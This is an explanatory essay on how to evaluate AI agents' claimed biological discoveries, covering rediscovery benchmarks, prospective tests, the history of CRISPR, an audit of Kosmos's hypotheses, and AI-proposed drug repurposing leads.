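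A language model judged every claim on 29 items, such as whether the agent had compared its explanation with a simpler one and whether the finding held up when the agent changed the analysis. Matching the original study's two main findings could add at most 10 points out of 100.

The four agents, all running on the same model, scored between 58.4 and 60.3, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They averaged 60.1 on the nine biological tasks and 59.1 on all 40. They earned about 80% of the points for evidence that a reader can trace and verify, but only 11–16% for controls and 9–14% for robustness. In one chemistry task, the data contained sharp spikes that could have been a real physical effect or a product of how the values between measurements were interpolated. An agent could find out by interpolating them another way, but the agents rarely ran such checks.

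For each task, Yang and colleagues set a literature date earlier than the original study's publication, and the judge compares an agent's claims only with work from before that date. The agents earned 83–87% of the points for novelty under this rule. Because the rule excludes the original study, an agent that repeats its published finding can still get full marks for novelty. That is reasonable for a simulated discovery, but a high novelty score doesn't show that the claim would be new today.

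The fixed date also can't remove anything from the model's training data. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, came out in 2026, so it may have been trained on any of the 40 studies. Yang and colleagues therefore claim only "protocol-level blindness", meaning that they kept the answers out of the agents' working files. Each agent attempted each task only once, and the researchers have not yet compared the judge's scores with those of human experts.

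### Tests that use only biological data

Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) contains 20 tasks based on published papers in computational biology. The agent receives the raw data, a research objective and a general plan, and has to produce results such as a table of genes whose activity differs between two groups. A program compares these with the published results. Gemini 4 Argon had the best average score by mid-October 2026, at 0.523 out of 1. Because the agent is given a plan, the test measures how well it carries out an analysis, not whether it can decide what to investigate.

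Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* introduced tasks that require more detective work. The developers removed descriptive information from real biological data, and the agent has to recover it. In one task, the agent must identify which genes researchers had suppressed in certain samples. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) published results on 5 November in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 81%. Most wrong answers were confident, so an agent's confidence is a poor reason to believe its claims.

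### What a good score supports

A good score on a rediscovery test is evidence that a system can do the analysis, at least on questions like those in the test. Such a test is sensible to require because an agent that can't find an effect everyone agrees on is unlikely to be reliable on a new one. But a good score is weaker evidence that the agent's next unfamiliar claim is true, mainly because testers choose data that they know contain an answer. Yang and colleagues, for example, included a study only if they could re-derive two of its main results from the data. When an agent searches a genome database, nobody knows beforehand whether the data contain an answer, and most of the patterns the agent considers may be noise.

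Suppose an agent detects 80% of real effects and wrongly reports 5% of noise patterns as real. On a test where every task contains a real effect, it scores 80%. In an open search where only 1 pattern in 100 is real, it would report about 8 real effects and 50 false ones for every 1,000 patterns, so about 14% of its findings would be true.

A rediscovery score is even weaker evidence that the next claim is new, because the correct answers in such a test are already known. An agent that is good at finding what other scientists would find in a data set will probably reproduce much of their work, published or not. Each finding therefore needs its own novelty check, and its own exposure tests if someone suspects a leak.

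### Fixing the question first and getting the answer later

In a prospective test, researchers fix the question and record the system's claims before anyone has the answer. A well-known example is CASP, a protein structure prediction competition held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have not yet published, so competitors can't look up the answers. Teams submit predictions by a deadline, and assessors then compare them with the experimental structures. The organisers count failures as well as successes.

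Swanson's original work was closer to this than most later attempts to reproduce it, because he published his hypothesis before the trial's results appeared. But the trial tested only one of his hypotheses.

The same design would work for an AI agent. Suppose an agent names 20 bacterial genes that it expects to protect against phages. The researchers deposit a dated copy of the list with the prompts, the exact model version and a rule for what will count as protection. They add 20 genes picked by a specialist and 20 chosen at random, and send all 60 to a laboratory without saying who picked which. If 11 of the agent's genes protect against phages and only 2 of the random ones do, the agent's choices are clearly better than chance. The specialist's results show whether they are also better than ordinary expertise. The researchers have to report the results for all 20 of the agent's genes,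 including the failures.

Such experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers may first want to use data that someone else has collected but held back. Yang and colleagues plan a two-phase version of their test, in which they will release the validation data only after an agent has recorded its claim and the criteria for judging it. This would be much cheaper than new laboratory work, but whoever holds the data could already know the answer, and the published study might still be in the model's training data.

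A prospective experiment can also confirm a claim that isn't new. Adam, a robot scientist that King and his colleagues built, formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran experiments to test them. In 2009 the team reported on 20 hypotheses about which genes encode certain "orphan" enzymes, whose genes were supposed to be unknown. The experiments supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. For another six, the team found strong evidence that was already published. Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans because its database was incomplete.

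## What the finding adds: a pattern, a mechanism or a use

Adam's other 12 hypotheses were useful as well as new, because biologists wanted to know which genes encoded those enzymes. Many new findings don't answer a question that anyone is asking. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million pairs, and nobody has written about most of them. An agent could report millions of real but weak correlations between these genes without repeating the literature, and hardly any would change what a biologist thinks or does.

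A finding can be very valuable even if all its parts were already known. For example, one of the main advances in CRISPR research came from comparing DNA sequences that were already public.

### The steps from pattern to use

Biological findings tend to become more valuable as people take them through four steps. CRISPR took 25 years to go through all four.

| Step | What someone has to show | CRISPR |
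|---|---|---|
| Pattern | The regularity is real, not chance or a measurement error | Evenly spaced repeats in microbes (1987 and the 1990s); DNA between the repeats matches phages (2005) |
| Tested association | The pattern holds in new data, or changing one part of it changes the other | Adding or removing phage DNA in the array changes a bacterium's resistance (2007) |
| Mechanism | How one thing brings about the other | RNA from the array guides proteins that cut matching DNA (2008–2012) |
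| Use | People can do something they couldn't do before | A protein cuts DNA at a site the researchers chose (2012) |

In 1987, Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues at Osaka University were sequencing a gene in *E. coli* when they found five nearly identical stretches of 29 DNA letters just beyond it, each separated from the next by 32 letters. They reported that they knew of nothing similar in other bacteria and did not know what the repeats were for. In the early 1990s Francisco Mojica, then a doctoral student at the University of Alicante, found similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe. He wrongly suggested that they helped the cell share out its DNA when it divides.

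In 2005 Mojica's group and two others independently reported that the DNA between CRISPR repeats often matches phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or plasmids, which are small DNA molecules that pass between bacteria. They found this by searching databases, as AI agents now do. According to Eric Lander's history *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016), Mojica checked about 4,500 of these stretches of DNA, and only 88 resembled any known sequence. About two-thirds of the 88 matched viruses or plasmids related to the microbe that carried the stretch. Lander also writes that one journal rejected Mojica's paper because its editor thought the key idea was already known, and another rejected it for lacking novelty and importance.

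The match suggested an obvious experiment, which Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues, mostly at the food company Danisco, published in 2007. They exposed a bacterium used to make yoghurt to phages and found that the survivors had added pieces of phage DNA to their arrays. Adding such a piece to an array made the bacteria resistant to the phage, and removing it made them vulnerable again. In 2012 Martin Jinek and colleagues, in the laboratories of Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, showed that they could direct the protein Cas9 to a chosen stretch of DNA by changing its guide RNA. British regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine in November 2023.

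A use sometimes comes before the mechanism is known. By 1997 laboratories were using the repeats to tell strains of tuberculosis apart, ten years before anyone showed what the repeats did for a bacterium. Doctors have also prescribed many drugs for decades without knowing how they work.

When Anthropic announced ART, it cited CRISPR, Taq polymerase and restriction enzymes. Bacteria use restriction enzymes to destroy viral DNA, and biologists turned them into tools for splicing genes. All three examples became major tools, so they don't show how often an odd finding leads to one, and nobody keeps a list of the odd repeats that didn't lead to one.

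### How much credit the first step deserves

*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* summarises a widely shared post in which Lucas Harrington, a co-founder of the CRISPR company Mammoth Biosciences, says that finding an odd cluster is often the easy part. He thinks people are giving this step too much credit and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Harrington wants AI companies to set a high bar now, so that people will appreciate the achievement when an AI system finds a fundamentally new biological mechanism.

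MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) describes a similar path to a breakthrough. Someone finds a strange sequence that encodes an interesting enzyme, works out what the enzyme does, and then learns to make it do something useful. ART is still at the first step, since nobody knows its function.

CRISPR's early history partly supports Harrington. Ishino's team came across the repeats while studying something else, and no one showed what the repeats did until 20 years later. But Harrington's standard would exclude the 2005 finding that CRISPR sequences matched phage DNA, a pattern found in databases without an experiment or a mechanism. Most biologists would call that a discovery. His argument works better as a warning against comparing a new pattern with CRISPR than as a definition of discovery.

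The best reply to him is that somebody has to decide which stretches of DNA to look at, even if an expert looking at the right one may easily spot an oddity. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* reports that MIT Technology Review considers it legitimate scientific work to narrow 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring, and finds it notable that a general-purpose chatbot did it. At ten minutes per candidate, a biologist would need about 33,000 hours, or nearly 17 years of full-time work, to go through them all. No laboratory would pay for that, so most of the candidates would go unread.

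The value of this narrowing depends on the quality of the shortlist. Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 belongs to an interesting unknown system, and a laboratory can study only 19. If it picks them at random, it has about a 2% chance of including at least one good candidate. If an agent's shortlist of 19 contains two, the proportion of good candidates is about 100 times higher than random selection would give on average. To measure the actual improvement, a laboratory would have to study the whole shortlist along with some candidates that the agent rejected. A single announced system isn't enough to estimate how often shortlisted candidates are good.

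MIT Technology Review also complains that asking whether Claude itself made a discovery allows only two answers, "breakthrough or bust". A report can avoid that choice by stating whether the finding adds a pattern, a mechanism or a use.

### A pattern has to beat chance

A shortlist is useless if its patterns are noise, and a language model can write a convincing explanation for almost any pattern. One way to check whether the patterns are real is to repeat the analysis with genes picked at random. If the random genes do about as well, the result isn't specific to the genes the agent named.

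Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, ran this kind of audit on Kosmos, the agent system that reproduced three unpublished or recent human findings. They checked three hypotheses that Kosmos had drawn from public data on radiation:

1. Cells with more active DNA-repair genes before irradiation differ in how strongly they switch on the genes controlled by p53, a protein that responds to DNA damage.
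2. In breast cancer cells, the activity of the gene *OGT* before irradiation predicts how far radiation turns one group of genes down, and the activity of *CDO1* predicts how far it turns another group up.
3. The average activity of 12 genes in a prostate tumour predicts how soon the cancer will return after radiotherapy and hormone treatment.

| Claim | Data | Result | Random genes that did at least as well | Nusrat and Nusrat's verdict |
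|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA repair and p53 | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% of 10,000 sets of five genes | False |
| *OGT* | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% of 10,000 genes | Not significant |
| *CDO1* | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% of 10,000 genes | Well supported |
| 12 genes, ranking of patients | 248 patients | Concordance of 0.613 | 1.66% of 5,000 sets of 12 genes | Unclear |
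| 12 genes, size of the effect | 248 patients | Hazard ratio of 2.46 | 37.4% of 5,000 sets of 12 genes | Unclear |

The audit counts *CDO1* as a success, DNA repair as a failure and the 12 genes as an unclear result. It is useful, but each verdict needs some qualification.

The audit shows that Kosmos had no good evidence for its DNA-repair claim, but calling the claim false is too strong, because four cell lines could hardly have shown anything. Nusrat and Nusrat used a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the cell lines, and four lines can be ordered in only 24 ways. By chance alone, 18 of the 24 orders (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction, which is almost exactly the share of random gene sets that did as well. Even a perfect correlation would occur by chance 8% of the time (2 orders of 24), so no result could have met the usual 5% threshold.

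*CDO1* was a clear outlier among random genes, but 0.39% of 20,000 genes is about 78, so dozens of others would probably have done as well. If Kosmos picked *CDO1* by scanning the data for strong correlations, a high rank was almost guaranteed. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they tested the hypotheses on the same data Kosmos had analysed. The genes that radiation makes more active were also more typical of the basal-like subtype of breast cancer, and *CDO1* might simply be more active in that subtype. Kosmos proposed that *CDO1* acts as a regulator. To test that, someone would have to switch the gene off, irradiate the cells and see whether the response changes.

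For the prostate signature, the two measures disagree. The concordance index is the share of pairs of patients in which the one with the higher score relapses first, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The signature scored 0.613, which is modestly useful and better than more than 98% of random signatures. The hazard ratio measures how much the risk of relapse rises for each one-unit increase in the score. A random signature whose scores barely vary between patients can have a large hazard ratio without separating the patients well. The concordance index doesn't have that problem, so it is probably the fairer way to compare signatures.

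The signature may still not be new in any interesting sense. Random sets of genes often predict how a cancer will develop, because the activity of many genes depends on how fast the tumour's cells divide. David Venet, Jacques Dumont and Vincent Detours (2011) compared 47 published signatures for breast cancer with random signatures of the same size, and 60% of the published ones were not significantly better predictors. Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that Kosmos's 12 genes also mostly track cell division. A literature search for that exact list of genes would return "not found", although doctors have long known that fast-dividing tumours are more dangerous. A checker should therefore test whether the signature still predicts relapse after accounting for a standard measure of cell division.

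Three hypotheses are too few to estimate how often Kosmos is right.

A real pattern should also hold under other reasonable analyses of the data. In *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure*, 30 agents running on three companies' models each planned a reanalysis of a published study of gene activity in the bacterium *Bacillus cereus*. They proposed 18 different workflows, and only one of the 30 plans matched the published one. Even counting only the five steps that can change the result, they proposed 11 different designs. An agent that runs only one of these designs can't tell whether its finding depends on that choice.

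### Known drugs for other diseases

Once a pattern or an idea looks better than chance, an experiment can test it. On 19 May 2026 *Nature* published papers on two agent systems whose ideas had been tested in the laboratory. They were Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, some of whose developers went on to build Kosmos. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes most of the hypotheses as straightforward claims that "this drug will work for that", which makes them good examples of what an experiment can add to known facts.

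**Ripasudil for dry macular degeneration.** *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) describes how Robin looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Two of Robin's agents search the literature, and a third, Finch, analyses laboratory data. The eye's light-sensing cells shed their worn-out tips, which a layer of cells behind them swallows and digests. Robin proposed making the cells in this layer swallow more, and identified ripasudil as a strong candidate for doing so.

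Much of this was already known. Doctors in Japan have used ripasudil for glaucoma since 2014, and biologists knew that it blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase. In 2015 Souska Zandi and colleagues linked Rho kinase to macular degeneration, though through immune cells rather than the layer that Robin chose. The experiments added the measurement that cells treated with ripasudil swallowed 1.89 times as much as cells given only the solvent. Robin also suggested measuring gene activity, and this showed a threefold rise in *ABCA1*, a gene for moving fats that researchers had already linked to the risk of the disease.

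The finding is an association tested in cells, with a clue to the mechanism. The experiments don't show that getting the cells to swallow more would slow the loss of sight. But because ripasudil already has a record as an eye drop, a trial of it would be easier to start than a trial of a new compound.

Robin's developers estimate that it cut the "cognitive labour" of a discovery cycle from about 900 human hours to less than two. The estimate covers reading, planning and analysis, but not the laboratory work or the years that trials in patients would take.

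Co-Scientist proposed KIRA6, a compound that blocks the stress-response enzyme IRE1α, as a treatment for acute myeloid leukaemia. Nobody had tested it in this cancer. In laboratory tests, it killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells.

The compound was new for this disease, but the approach of blocking IRE1α was not. In 2016, Haibo Sun and colleagues reported that other IRE1α blockers kill acute myeloid leukaemia cells, and proposed the enzyme as a target for treatment. The claim is therefore "partly known", in the labels used for a literature search. The selectivity figure is the most useful addition, because many chemicals kill cancer cells in a dish, but sparing healthy cells is difficult.

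It's also unclear whether KIRA6 works by blocking IRE1α, the effect that made it a candidate. Mohamed Mahameed and colleagues reported in 2019 that it also strongly blocks KIT, a protein that helps to drive some cases of this leukaemia. A simple test would be to remove IRE1α from the leukaemia cells and add KIRA6. If the cells still die, KIRA6 must be killing them in some other way. Co-Scientist's task was to find new uses for existing drugs, but KIRA6 is a research chemical, so it lacks the head start that ripasudil has as an approved medicine.

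**Vorinostat for liver fibrosis.** *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, by Yuan Guan, Gary Peltz and colleagues (*Advanced Science*, 2025), describes an early result from Google's Co-Scientist. The system suggested three kinds of drug for liver fibrosis, a buildup of scar tissue in the liver. All three affect how cells package and read their DNA, and two kinds reduced fibrosis in small clumps of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. One of the effective drugs was vorinostat, which US regulators had approved in 2006 for a lymphoma of the skin.

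Vorinostat blocks enzymes called histone deacetylases. Toshiro Niki and colleagues reported in 1999 that another drug of this type stopped rat liver cells from turning into the kind that makes scar tissue, so biologists already had reason to expect an effect from vorinostat. The new experiments added evidence from human tissue for a drug that doctors can already prescribe, which matters more for treatment than for understanding the disease.

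In a commentary that *Nature* published with the two papers, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine sees the systems as part of a move towards "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step". He points out that the systems' validated hypotheses mostly recombine facts already in the literature, such as known drug mechanisms and established biological pathways. He considers it an open question whether such systems can go beyond recombination.

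Elemento's description fits all three drugs, but recombination isn't a weakness in itself. Mojica combined known repeats with known phage sequences, and Swanson combined known papers on fish oil and blood. It's better to judge what a recombination adds by how confidently a specialist would have predicted the result. Most people who knew the 2016 work on IRE1α would probably have expected KIRA6 to kill leukaemia cells, so that success added fairly little. Fewer specialists would have expected a glaucoma drug to work for dry macular degeneration. A team can measure this by asking several specialists, before the experiment, how likely each drug is to work.

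A gap in the literature can also mean that somebody tried the idea and it failed. A company that tests a drug on eye cells and sees no effect may never publish the result. Both systems' developers ask for better access to negative and unpublished results. Without these results, an agent that looks for untested combinations will sometimes propose ones that others have already tried and abandoned.

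### Rediscoveries, extensions and leads

Research teams also differ in how they label what their agents find. Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, describe ASCollab, a network of agents that explores a data set without a predefined question. Each agent has its own expertise and working style. In every round, it chooses a topic, analyses the data and writes a report. Other agents then review the report for support, soundness, significance and originality.

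Liu and colleagues ran ASCollab on three groups of patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. They sort its findings into rediscoveries of established cancer genes and markers, extensions of known pathways, and proposals for new treatment targets. The extensions concern ferroptosis, an iron-dependent form of cell death.

These labels describe how a finding relates to prior work, not how good the evidence is. Newer findings often have weaker evidence. A rediscovered cancer gene is the least new kind of finding but usually the most reliable, because other scientists have already confirmed it in different patients. A proposed target has no such support. Liu and colleagues say that laboratory tests remain indispensable.

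ASCollab's internal review doesn't replace those tests. The reviewing agents can read an agent's code but can't run it. The system also accepts a fixed share of the reports in each round, so an accepted report did better than the rejected ones but didn't necessarily meet a set standard.

OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (October 2026), which describes its work with the company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research, uses a more modest word, "lead". A lead is something worth testing, so the word indicates how far along a finding is, but not how new it is.

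The data came from an earlier laboratory study, *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* (Wigdor, Rohani and colleagues, 2026), which reports the effects of disrupting 1,947 disease-related genes in mouse brains, measured in more than 7.7 million cells. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that 1,946 agents running on GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model for biology, then analysed the results in 32 minutes. Each agent took one disrupted gene, examined how the cells had changed, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. A program combined their reports into a searchable map.

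*Тысячи ИИ-агентов OpenAI за 32 минуты перелопатили данные миллионов клеток мозга* (Antipov, 2026) describes two of the leads. One concerns *Tsc1* and *Tsc2*, a pair of genes that help control cell growth. Mutations in either can cause tuberous sclerosis, a disease in which benign tumours grow in the brain and other organs. In several groups of neurons, disrupting *Tsc1* had similar effects to disrupting *Tsc2*. In the cerebellum, though, losing *Tsc2* changed the activity of dozens of genes involved in signalling between neurons, while losing *Tsc1* had a much weaker effect.

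Doctors already knew that problems in the cerebellum are more common with mutations in the human version of *Tsc2* than with mutations in the human version of *Tsc1*. The lead adds a particular group of neurons to examine. Antipov says the agents narrowed the questions for the next experiments and did not find a new disease mechanism. Before doing those experiments, researchers should check that the disruption worked as well for *Tsc1* as for *Tsc2* and reached as many cells in the cerebellum. If either differed, the difference between the genes may come from the method.

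The other lead concerns *Dctn1*, a gene that helps neurons move material within the cell. Mutations in it can cause Perry syndrome, a rare disease with symptoms like those of Parkinson's. When the researchers disrupted *Dctn1*, the genes for making cholesterol became more active. The agents connected this with earlier papers on how cells transport cholesterol and suggested that neurons make more cholesterol when they can't distribute it normally.

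This lead combines claims at different steps. The cholesterol genes rose after a deliberate change to *Dctn1*, which is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation between genes in tumours. The rise could still be due to chance, because 1,947 disruptions and about 20,000 measured genes make 39 million comparisons in each type of cell. Several cholesterol genes are less likely to rise together by chance than one gene is to rise alone, though related genes often move together for other reasons. The transport explanation is a proposed mechanism that nobody has tested, and the possible link with neurodegeneration is even more speculative.

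The study's main comparison doesn't show whether such explanations are right. Experts read 20 pairs of reports, one from the many-agent system and one from a single agent, without knowing which was which. They preferred the many-agent report in 45 of 60 judgments and the single agent's in 10, with five ties. As EconoTimes points out, this measures preference, not accuracy. In the largest test, the many-agent system cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11. A report with more references can look more convincing even if its explanation is wrong. The 60 judgments also cover only 20 pairs, so they are weaker evidence than judgments of 60 different pairs would be.

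The time saved is uncertain too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) reports that the researchers estimated a person would need several months to a year for the same review, but did not time anyone doing it. Even if the estimate is right, the saving applies to reading and analysis, and producing leads faster leaves more of them waiting for laboratory tests.

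A report would be clearer if it gave each finding two labels, one for how it relates to prior work and one for the step it has reached. The rise in the cholesterol genes could be labeled "not found in the literature, seen after disrupting the gene in mice", if a search supports that, and the explanation "partly known, untested". Labels also need updating as results come in. Zitnik proposes that scientists choose which experiments to pursue while an AI system keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Anyone could use such a record to count how many of a system's leads held up.

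For *Dctn1*, the researchers propose checking whether disrupting the gene changes where cholesterol ends up inside neurons, and whether restoring its normal distribution protects the cells. If the distribution doesn't change, the agents' explanation is probably wrong, and something else must explain the increased activity of the cholesterol genes.
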